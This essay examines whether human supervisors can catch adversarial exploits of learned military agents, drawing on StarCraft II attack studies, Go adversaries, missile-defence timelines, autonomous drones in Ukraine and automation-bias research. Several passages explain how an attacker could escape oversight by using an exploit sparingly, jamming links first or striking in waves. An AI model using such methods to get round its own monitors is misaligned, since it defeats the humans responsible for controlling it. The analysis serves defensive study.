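The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, recommended keeping people in or on the loop because attacks designed for machines typically don't affect people. For example, researchers have altered a turtle so that an image classifier labels it a rifle, but a person still sees a turtle. Amoroso and colleagues gave much the same reason for keeping people in or on the loop.

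His argument works well when the screen shows both the original picture and the machine's label. A supervisor who must approve each shot can then spot the mistake before it does harm. An agent that commands troops may not show its supervisor a label. It issues orders, and the supervisor has to judge whether they make sense.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023) came closest to testing an attack of this kind in a realistic battle. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, used a version of StarCraft II with military symbols and terrain, speeds and weapon ranges modelled on real ones. A learned agent commanded a blue force of tanks, infantry, scouts, mortars and aircraft against a red force that followed a script. In one scenario, developed by Army experts, the blue force attacked across a dry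 riverbed. In the other, it defended Fort Irwin, an army base in California.

The simulated attacker had full access to the agent's network and could alter the map image and unit data on their way to the agent. The researchers wanted the alterations to be too slight for a person to see, but they don't report testing this on people. They ran 100 battles at each level of alteration, for two scenarios and two training methods. In three of the four combinations, even slight alterations caused a steep drop in the agent's median score, which depended mainly on how many units each side destroyed.

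A supervisor looking at the map could have seen blue troops moving back and forth around one spot, aircraft straying off course, and the agent repeatedly sending forces to areas with no enemies. The map still showed the enemy's real positions. In one attack across the riverbed that the researchers examined closely, these misdirected orders were already frequent in the first 50 time steps of the simulation. Without interference, the blue force would have destroyed most of the enemy within about 100 time steps.

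The supervisor would have needed to know the agent well to interpret its behavior, though. At Fort Irwin, the agent normally defended the base by aggressively pursuing the red force, but under attack it retreated to the bottom of the map. An officer who had never watched the agent might have thought retreating was the more natural way to defend a base. A strange order from a strong agent also isn't necessarily a bad one, as AlphaGo's move 37 showed. Aircraft that leave the expected route may be lost, or they may be flanking the enemy.

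Slight alterations to the agent's inputs gave the attacker results that varied widely from battle to battle, while larger ones were more reliable but easier to see. A supervisor who checks those inputs can therefore limit the enemy to less reliable attacks, even without catching any.

Only one agent mostly resisted the attack, and it was poorly trained and scored lower in ordinary battles. When the researchers stopped another agent's training early, it resisted similarly. The alterations rarely changed either agent's orders. This is further evidence that an agent with better average performance can have a worse worst case. It also suggests that a supervisor might do better to switch to a simpler agent than to take command personally, though Dabholkar and colleagues did not test switching agents.

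### Deceptions that the supervisor shares

Danks makes an exception for intelligence and surveillance. There is too much sensor data for people to go through, so machines increasingly process it first. A sensor may pass on only what its software flags as unusual and discard the original images. If an attack has corrupted that selection, the supervisor gets a false picture of the battlefield and cannot check it against the originals.

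*Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes a simpler example from navigation. A false radio signal sent from half a mile away made a drone's GPS receiver report that the drone was rising straight up, and the drone responded by descending sharply. An operator relying on the same receiver would have seen the drone climb too high and correct itself, as it should, while someone standing in the field would have seen it drop. The drone used an ordinary autopilot, so the experiment did not test the blind spots of learned policies, but a learned policy that receives a false position has the same problem.

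The supervisor's best cue is a conflict between two sources that the enemy has not corrupted together. For instance, a drone's camera may show a coastline where the map shows a town. The conflict may exist from the start of the attack, but it helps only if the supervisor looks at both sources and has reason to compare them. If the camera feed is also false, or the radio link is down, the supervisor may have no cue at all. Even an accurate display may not be enough. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) found in a small study that people could not distinguish the stealthiest input attacks on simple simulated machines from normal operation.

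Making operators more suspicious could help them notice an exploit, but it may also worsen the team's performance. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* reports on 32 air-force officers who operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios involving possible cyber-attacks. Teams performed worse when the operator was more suspicious. This is only a correlation, and a vehicle that is behaving badly would both arouse suspicion and lower performance. Still, an operator who spends time checking a vehicle that is working properly has less time for the mission.

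### Losses that look like bad luck

An enemy with a reliable exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, since a long run of victories would prompt an investigation. Any single loss by the agent may then look ordinary, even to a supervisor who watches closely.

The hypothetical agent from the earlier calculation shows how slowly evidence of an exploit builds up. It wins 98% of ordinary engagements and 5% of those in its blind spot, so if the enemy triggers the blind spot in one engagement out of ten, it wins 88.7% overall. Suppose its supervisors investigate whenever it loses at least two out of ten engagements. This rule gives a false alarm in fewer than 2% of sets of ten when no exploit is in use, but it detects an exploit in only 31% of sets when one is. If the supervisors instead wait for thirty engagements and investigate after three or more losses, they detect the exploit about 67% of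 the time, again with a false alarm rate of about 2%.

By then the exploit will have made the agent lose nearly three engagements that it should have won. That may be acceptable if each loss is a cheap drone, but not if it is a ship.

The calculation also makes detection look easier than it would be, because it assumes that supervisors know the agent's normal loss rate and that this rate stays constant. In a war, the rate changes with the weather, the terrain and the enemy's skill. The thirty engagements may also be spread across ten operators, none of whom sees more than one suspicious loss. Someone has to collect their records and look for what the losses have in common. That person could have the agent withdrawn or retrained, but only after the losses that revealed the problem.

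### From the Go board to the battlefield

The Go attacks worked partly because KataGo is free to download. An enemy who can't get a copy of a combat agent must practise against an imitation, and Go offers some evidence of how well that works. Wang and colleagues tested their cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. That is remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, but an army could not rely on an attack that fails more than nine times out of ten.

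People transferred the attack much better. Once they understood the idea, they used it to beat both of those programs and at least two others. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to protect an agent by keeping its software secret.

An attacker doesn't need to see inside the agent. Jiang and colleagues' adversaries could interact with the victim but had no access to its network. They could also see what the victim observed, which a real enemy rarely could. But all these attacks need practice. Peng and colleagues' method took about two million practice battles to train two neutral units in the eight-soldier scenario. An enemy can't fight that many real battles, so it needs a good simulation and a copy or imitation of the agent. If the simulation is wrong, the exploit may fail on its first real use, which could warn the supervisor.

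The attackers in Go also trained against a target that didn't change. Gleave and colleagues think this is realistic for safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles, because developers normally freeze such a system's policy after testing so that further training can't introduce new faults. If armies treat combat agents the same way, an enemy who finds an exploit can use it until the next update.

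Updating an agent helps for a while, as it did with KataGo until researchers trained new adversaries against the updated program. In war, the enemy would also have to obtain the updated agent, which could take months.

Retraining can make an agent perform worse when it is not under attack. When Peng and colleagues retrained a victim against their neutral units in one scenario, its win rate under attack rose from zero to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. An army would be unlikely to accept that unless it expected attacks most of the time. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting learned drone controllers, also cites research in which retraining made such attacks less successful but did not stop them.

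Developers could instead make the agent less predictable. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, had a simulated drone switch among several policies as attacks on it changed. It avoided obstacles more often than drones with a single hardened policy. The simulation concerned civil airspace, but a combat agent could use the same approach. But switching policies would make it harder for the supervisor to learn what the agent's normal behaviour looks like, and that knowledge is the supervisor's main defence against attacks that fool only the machine.

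Another possible defence is to train against a population of different agents, which Wang and colleagues suggest might produce a more robust agent than self-play does. Drone researchers already train against varied opponents. *AgilePE* (2026), on drones that chase each other, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe agents becoming too specialised against their training opponents and discuss more variety as a remedy. This is probably only a partial remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents for a two-player game against a whole league of opponents, froze them, and then trained exploiters against them, which succeeded about 94% of the time. Most agents from two-player training, which included the league, were still harder to exploit than an agent that had trained alone.

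Unlike Go, battles are full of hidden information. In *AgilePE*, the evader's whole aim is to stay out of the other drone's sight. Hidden information makes it harder for an enemy to know when the agent has entered its blind spot, but it doesn't prevent exploitation. The neutral units in StarCraft II won with a partial view, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains to exploit weak play using what it has seen in earlier hands. Hidden information hurts the supervisor more than the attacker, at least compared with Go. Anyone watching KataGo could check whether a ring was in danger, but the decisive part of a battlefield trap may be behind a hill.

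Dust, rain or bad light could protect the agent by spoiling an alteration that fools a camera in a laboratory. *SABER*, a programme web page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, states that researchers typically test attacks in much cleaner conditions than those on a battlefield. It adds that nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the risk to fielded systems remains largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that there was no well-developed way to test such systems for these weaknesses.

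DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes exercises, each lasting at least a week, in which a team of attackers will try to disrupt autonomous ground vehicles and drones. The attackers' knowledge of the systems will range from full to almost none, and their attacks will vary in stealth. The design is well suited to the dispute about oversight because DARPA will judge the attackers partly by how much they degrade the decisions of a human on the loop. The work was under way by February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the defence company BAE Systems.

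The programme focuses on models that classify sensor data, so it will probably reveal more about deceptive inputs than about enemies who lure a learned policy into bad tactics. Outsiders may not learn the results, since the exercises require a security clearance and DARPA must approve anything participants publish.

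## Is there time to step in?

A supervisor who recognises an exploit still has to stop it before it does damage. In the Go game that Pelrine analysed, a supervisor of KataGo would have had 115 moves to act. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon may have a few seconds, and pressing a button is only a small part of what they have to do in that time.

### Where the time goes

Five things have to happen between the first visible sign of an exploit and a successful override. The supervisor notices the sign, understands what it means and decides to act. The command then travels to the agent and takes effect. The override comes in time only if

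noticing + understanding + deciding + sending + taking effect < intervention window.

How quickly a supervisor notices an exploit depends on where they are looking and how many agents they have to watch. Understanding it takes longer if nobody has seen the trick before. Deciding whether to step in may involve other people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes air-defence units in which a control station launches the missiles, a battalion headquarters coordinates several such stations, and an Air Force authority grants permission to engage. Sending the order requires a working link. Once the order arrives, the remaining delay is mostly physical, since a drone needs time to turn round and a launcher needs time to fire.

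Most of the available figures for how long a person needs to step in come from driving. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Viteznik cites studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. Viteznik proposes a legal minimum of five seconds, in the middle of that range.

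Five seconds is probably too short for a supervisor to respond to an unfamiliar exploit. Drivers in takeover studies usually know that they are about to take control, so the figures leave out most of the time needed to notice that a machine has gone wrong. They also look up at an ordinary road, whereas the supervisor of a combat agent has to judge whether a strange manoeuvre is a mistake. In Viteznik's military example, one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the operator had just under ten seconds and did not prevent the loss. She grants that a five-second minimum would not have fixed that problem, and argues only that it makes a fix possible.

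Requiring approval leaves time to step in when the agent's own side chooses when to act, as in an attack on a building that will still be there in an hour. It doesn't in defence, because an incoming missile can hit before anyone approves a response.

### Aegis and Patriot

US Navy destroyers defend themselves with Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and weapons. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, Aegis compresses the process from detection to engagement "into seconds", and operators select the weapon.

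A more exact figure comes from the destroyer USS Carney, which spent almost eight months, until May 2024, shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthis launched from Yemen. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, reports that the ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson, put the response to a ballistic missile at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. At about 3,000 miles an hour, the speed Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gives in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a missile covers roughly 8 to 17 miles in that time. In those seconds the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming towards them and whether they could hit it, and make sure nobody was on deck. That left little time to also check whether the enemy had found a way to mislead the computer.

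The enemy can further reduce the time to step in. In January 2024 a cruise missile came within a mile of another destroyer, USS Gravely, before the crew's last line of defence, an automated gun called Phalanx, shot it down. Destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At an assumed 600 miles an hour, a missile is 48 seconds away at eight miles and six seconds away at one. An analyst quoted in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* suggested it may have flown low over the sea, where a ship detects a missile late. An attacker who combined a low approach with an exploit would leave the supervisor hardly any time to understand what was happening.

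The Army's Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, with a person in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a person on the loop. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. Crews therefore used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, although the Army had originally told them not to.

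Patriot's operators can still abort an interceptor for a short time after launch. But Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points where an operator can influence how the system chooses its engagements. An operator who stops one bad shot may therefore be unable to prevent the same mistake with the next target. Patriot's firing rules came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system, not from machine learning, so Patriot's record indicates how long a supervisor would have to step in but not how a learned agent would fail.

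Some defences leave no time for a person to step in. Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, destroys incoming rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds, and Viteznik exempts it from her five-second rule.

### Two illustrations

The figures in the table are invented, and only the 15-second length of the missile engagement is based on Robertson's range.

In the missile example, a learned agent assigns a ship's interceptors to incoming missiles. The enemy fires a real missile and a decoy, and the agent neglects the real missile because it overrates the decoy. The agent commits its interceptors to the decoy three seconds after detection. Another interceptor must launch within 15 seconds of detection to save the ship, so a human has 12 seconds to step in.

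In the drone example, a learned agent uses a group of reconnaissance drones to watch a road for four hours. Enemy trucks lure the drones away so that a convoy can pass 90 minutes later. The supervisor checks on the drones every 20 minutes, and so notices the diversion after 10 minutes on average.

| | Missile defence, unfamiliar exploit | Missile defence, familiar exploit | Drone operation |
|---|---|---|---|
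| Noticing | 3 s | 1 s | 10 min |
| Understanding | 5 s | 1 s | 15 min |
| Deciding | 2 s | 1 s | 10 min |
| Sending | 1 s | 1 s | 2 min |
| Taking effect | 3 s | 3 s | 8 min |
| **Total delay** | **14 s** | **7 s** | **45 min** |
| **Intervention window** | **12 s** | **12 s** | **90 min** |

The ship's supervisor is two seconds too late against an exploit he has never seen, but has five seconds to spare against one he knows. Knowing the exploit therefore saves him seven seconds, while an instant connection and an instant launch would together save four. If real delays are similar, training supervisors on known exploits would help more than faster equipment, though it would not help the first crew to face a new exploit.

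The drone supervisor has plenty of time to step in. His delays depend on how often he checks and whom he has to consult, much more than on how fast people think. If he checked only once an hour, noticing could take up to 60 minutes and the whole process up to 95, and the convoy would get through.

A long operation can also contain very short engagements. Suppose the same drones are armed, and the lure causes one of them to dive at a bus. The mission still lasts four hours, but the supervisor has only the length of the dive to step in, unless the drone needs human approval before it attacks.

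### The Army's simulations

The best-known military evidence that supervision causes delays comes from a US programme called System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU). A panelist described it in October 2020 at an Army conference where reporters were not allowed to name participants. According to Breaking Defense, real soldiers controlled simulated drones and ground robots that reinforced a company of 200 to 300 troops. The robots could organise themselves, recognise threats and deal with them. The panelist said that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". He or she added that sending a person a picture of the target and waiting for them to press the fire button was "an eternity at machine speed", and that an army that slowed its AI to human speed would lose.

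Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* states that interrupted units lost to units with less human involvement. The remarks in Breaking Defense don't quite support this, because the panelist's comment about losing was a prediction, not a result.

The original research doesn't settle the matter, because neither DARPA nor the Army seems to have published the results. DARPA's programme summary, *SESU*, gives only the aim and the design. A small unit was to disrupt a much larger and better-armed enemy, using many cheap autonomous vehicles, mission-planning software, and sensors and weapons that worked together. The programme is now complete, but it remains unclear how many battles the researchers ran, how long the interruptions lasted and how much worse the interrupted forces did.

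Even if the panelist was right about the delay, the simulations probably provide little evidence about exploits. Breaking Defense describes a radically simplified environment in which the AI could recognise targets much better than it could in the real world, and mentions no enemy trained to exploit the swarm. Interrupting an agent that is acting well only slows it down, but some interruptions might have been worthwhile if an enemy had been steering the agent into a blind spot.

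The Army has also had better experiences with human control. Breaking Defense (2019) described an earlier wargame in which the attacking side's drones found the defenders before its ground vehicles were in place to strike. The defenders noticed the drones and used the time to prepare. The attackers still won, but less decisively than they wanted. They added more human control in further runs, and after the second or third run with all the advanced systems, they could coordinate the air and ground robots. The faster machines were of limited use in this game until people learned to time the attack. The account gives no measure of delay either.

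Human approval can also add delay without improving safety. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. If that person cannot properly check the machine's reasoning, the delay does not reduce the army's risk. Even so, a quick check can still catch obvious errors, according to the same article.

### When there is no link

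In the table, sending a command takes either one second or two minutes. If the enemy jams the link, the command may not arrive until the jamming ends, which can be after the battle.

Engineers have to decide beforehand what an agent does when it loses contact. If it may act only with approval, it stops, and the enemy can disable it with a jammer instead of an exploit. The SESU panelist complained about this. Approval also needs a lot of data, because the person has to see at least one clear picture of the target and often video. If the agent carries on without a link, nobody can override it, so an enemy who has an exploit has a good reason to jam the link just before using the exploit.

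The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards drones that can continue an attack when the link to their operator is jammed. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that until recently both sides used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack. An operator chose the target and the drone locked onto it, so jamming the link at the end no longer saved the target. With this method a person still chooses the target but can no longer correct the choice.

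Some drones have since chosen targets themselves. ntv reported in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (June 2026) a Ukrainian arms maker's claim that autonomous drones had attacked soldiers in a test near Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the test took place about two years before his article and that ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told journalists that AI had identified the targets within an area people had selected. The published evidence for this case is mainly his account.

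A Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported investigators' findings on 24 August. The drones flew in a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas, and sent out no radio signals. The Russians had not encrypted the data on the drones' small Nvidia computers, where Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of targets the drones had learned to recognise. The experts concluded that an operator programs a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone itself picks its final target, such as a propane tank.

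This account comes from one side of the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. This is compatible with the earlier claim about Bakhmut because the drones there were Ukrainian. Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

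The drone at Zaporizhzhia hit a wall before it reached its target, and the debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Nothing suggests that anyone exploited a blind spot. But once such a drone is in the air, no supervisor can turn it away from a wall, a crowd or a decoy, however early he sees the danger and however well he understands the drone's weaknesses.

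### Stopping the second use

Much of an exploit's value to the enemy comes from repeating it. A supervisor who has no time to stop the first use may still have time to ground the agent, change its orders or switch it to another mode before the enemy uses the exploit again. The gap between uses can be far longer than a single engagement.

USS Carney's deployment suggests how long such gaps can be. The ship engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in less than eight months, an average of about once every four or five days, although each response to a ballistic missile took only seconds. The crew learned between attacks. Robertson said that most of their anxiety came after the first engagement, before they knew the pattern, and that they later found some targets predictable enough to engage with the ship's five-inch gun. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the crew were learning the enemy's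 habits rather than discovering a fault in their own system.

How many losses a supervisor can prevent depends on how many times the enemy can use the exploit before the supervisor reacts. Suppose the enemy plans to use it forty times, and the supervisor reviews each loss afterwards with a one in three chance of recognising what happened. If the uses come one at a time, with long enough gaps, on average he will recognise the exploit after the third loss and prevent the other 37. If they come in waves of ten, he will almost certainly recognise it after the first wave, since the chance of missing it ten times in a row is under 2%, but he will already have lost ten engagements. If all forty come at once, he will lose all forty, however good he is at recognising exploits afterwards. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an enemy would want to use an exploit many times at once.

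Operators also need to know how the last engagement went. A drone without an antenna can't send back any information, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when drones fly jammed missions behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards. The Russians launched their drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, so they could have held back the next wave, but they would have needed another source, such as a reconnaissance flight, to learn that the last one had gone wrong. Losing the link can therefore leave operators unable to override a drone and without the evidence that would justify grounding the rest.

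A pause also doesn't guarantee the right remedy. After the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, commanders kept the launchers on standby to get a second look at each target. The second shootdown happened when an officer ordered the launchers to ready without meaning to fire, and the system, still in automatic mode, engaged at once. No enemy was exploiting Patriot in that case, but an enemy who was would also be looking for a way around the new procedure.

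An attack that decides the battle at its first use is worse for the supervisor. If an exploit blinds a country's air defences on the first night of a war, or sinks the only carrier in the area, it hardly matters that the supervisor would have stopped a second attempt. An enemy with a reliable exploit would be wise to save it for such an occasion. But an enemy who has practised only on an imitation of the agent can't be sure that his exploit is reliable. He must either try it in a minor battle first, which gives the supervisor a chance to see it, or risk the decisive battle on an untested exploit. Supervision between engagements is therefore most useful against enemies who lack a faithful copy of the agent.

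When a large swarm arrives all at once, a supervisor has no time between threats to step in. USS Carney faced 19 threats on 19 October 2023. Had they arrived together, spending five seconds on each would have taken 95 seconds, several times as long as the response to one ballistic missile. A supervisor could save time by giving all his agents one command. This is a reasonable way to stop his own attacking swarm when its members share a blind spot, provided they still have a link to him. If he stops his defending agents, though, the enemy's drones keep coming, so he would need another defence ready to take over.

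The US military is preparing for such attacks by taking people out of individual engagements. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, wants future systems to identify a threat and select the right interceptor without having to involve a human, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). A commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, proposes that people make their judgements before the engagement, when they have time. If an enemy attacked such a defence in a single large wave with a working exploit, the operators would probably discover the exploit from the damage it caused.

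## Do supervisors notice when a trusted machine is wrong?

A supervisor with 90 minutes to step in can still miss an exploit if nothing makes him suspect one. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with people who watch gauges, autopilots or screens. In nearly all of their experiments, the researchers plant the fault, and no enemy chooses when it happens or tries to hide it. The supervisor of a combat agent would therefore probably do worse than these results suggest.

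### Watching for something rare

People often miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They had got used to finding nothing and gave up sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

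The better a combat agent is, the more easily its supervisor can miss its errors. If its blind spot comes up once in a thousand engagements, the supervisor gets almost no practice at spotting it. Once an enemy starts triggering the blind spot often, the supervisor should miss it less, but the first few times, the supervisor will have spent months watching the agent succeed.

A machine's steady good record also makes people check it less. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated flight task. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system occasionally missed a fault, which the volunteers then had to catch. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when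 it alternated between high and low.

In a second experiment the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they were very good at catching the faults the system missed, however reliable it was. The faults were therefore visible, but people overlooked them when they were busy with other tasks and the machine seemed to be working. An officer is in roughly the same position when he supervises an agent that wins 98% of its engagements while also answering the radio.

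### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, again with a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention, while others had only the gauges. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97% of those events. When the gauges showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65% of the time.

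A supervisor who waits for the agent to report trouble may notice fewer problems than one who gets no reports. Errors of omission, where the supervisor misses a problem the agent didn't report, are probably the greater danger with exploits, because an exploited agent tends to report that nothing is wrong, as KataGo did in games it was about to lose.

Military versions of these experiments are newer and have concentrated on errors of commission. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI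 or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. People therefore seem more willing to defer to AI when they have a little familiarity with it, and less willing when they have a lot. They also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures include cases where people were right to defer.

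*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to get the answer, a cadet had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to an AI's wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for a member of the public. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the experimenters described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often the public switched.

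This is the best recent evidence that soldiers can resist a machine's mistakes, but the cadets gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, an advantage that most supervisors lack. A supervisor who approves an agent's orders usually sees the order first and may never form an independent view. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because nobody had to notice a problem that the machine had failed to flag. They also can't show that military training made the difference, because the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the public did, and took the survey three years after the public.

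Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did (44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1%), and they conclude that both groups were more prone to undue distrust than to undue trust. These percentages are probably misleading. The 516 trials behind the cadets' figure roughly match the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start and sensibly kept it, which makes it poor evidence of how often a supervisor would wrongly override a machine.

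### Losing the picture and the skill

Even a supervisor who distrusts the agent has to know what is going on before he can correct it. Psychologists call this knowledge situational awareness. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, had volunteers make navigation decisions with a computer adviser that did varying amounts of the work, and then made the adviser fail. Volunteers with poorer situational awareness then took longer to decide on their own. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from doing a task to watching it.

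An accident in December 2024 gives an idea of how long a trained crew can take to recover from a mistake, even after a plain warning. During a Houthi attack, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. At 11:25 the carrier group's legal officer noticed markings for a friendly aircraft on the supposed missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that investigators found the ship's commanding officer "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. A series of problems led to the mistake, so it isn't a clear case of people trusting a machine too much, and the accounts don't suggest that the Houthis caused it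 on purpose.

Supervisors may also gradually lose the skill they need to notice a machine's errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed. If officers similarly get out of practice at planning manoeuvres because an agent does it for them, they will also get worse at judging the agent's plans.

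### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case of people trusting a machine that was wrong is the Patriot air defence system's shooting down of two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war. The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

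According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the missile crew then sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. Viteznik gives a time of only about ten seconds for one of the shootdowns, perhaps because she counts only the time left to veto the computer.

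The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Patriot crew had no other good way to check whether the aircraft was friendly, because their battery's main communications equipment had not arrived and they could not see the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. The British inquiry thought that this picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been the right override here, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the Tornado had really been a missile.

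The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the inquiry had found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq had. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at identifying false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". The two findings are compatible because the crew did what the Army had taught them to do, and that training contributed to the mistake.

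The Register (2004) reported that two Patriot missiles hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 on 2 April as he flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing him. This time the system had displayed a nonexistent ballistic missile. Its track looked like a real threat, and the crew had even less time to question it than the first crew had. The Patriots launched unintentionally when an officer readied the launchers.

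In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Anything that appeared on a Patriot screen was therefore far more likely to be a friend than an enemy, but the crews had learned to expect missiles. The board wanted operators to be more involved, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

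Hawley, who worked on the Army's response to the accidents, similarly thought that designers had automated Patriot without sufficiently considering what its operators would still have to do. He thought the Army then trained crews in routine drills rather than judgement. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He also doubted that people are well suited to monitoring a system for long periods and then suddenly having to act.

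An enemy who knew how broad Patriot's criteria were might have tried to make it fire at friendly aircraft, but nothing suggests that Iraq did.

### Errors that people passed on

More recent cases involve software that advises people rather than acting on its own. In spring 2026, during its war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*), and Ynetnews gives the details (2026, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report,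 and sent it out.

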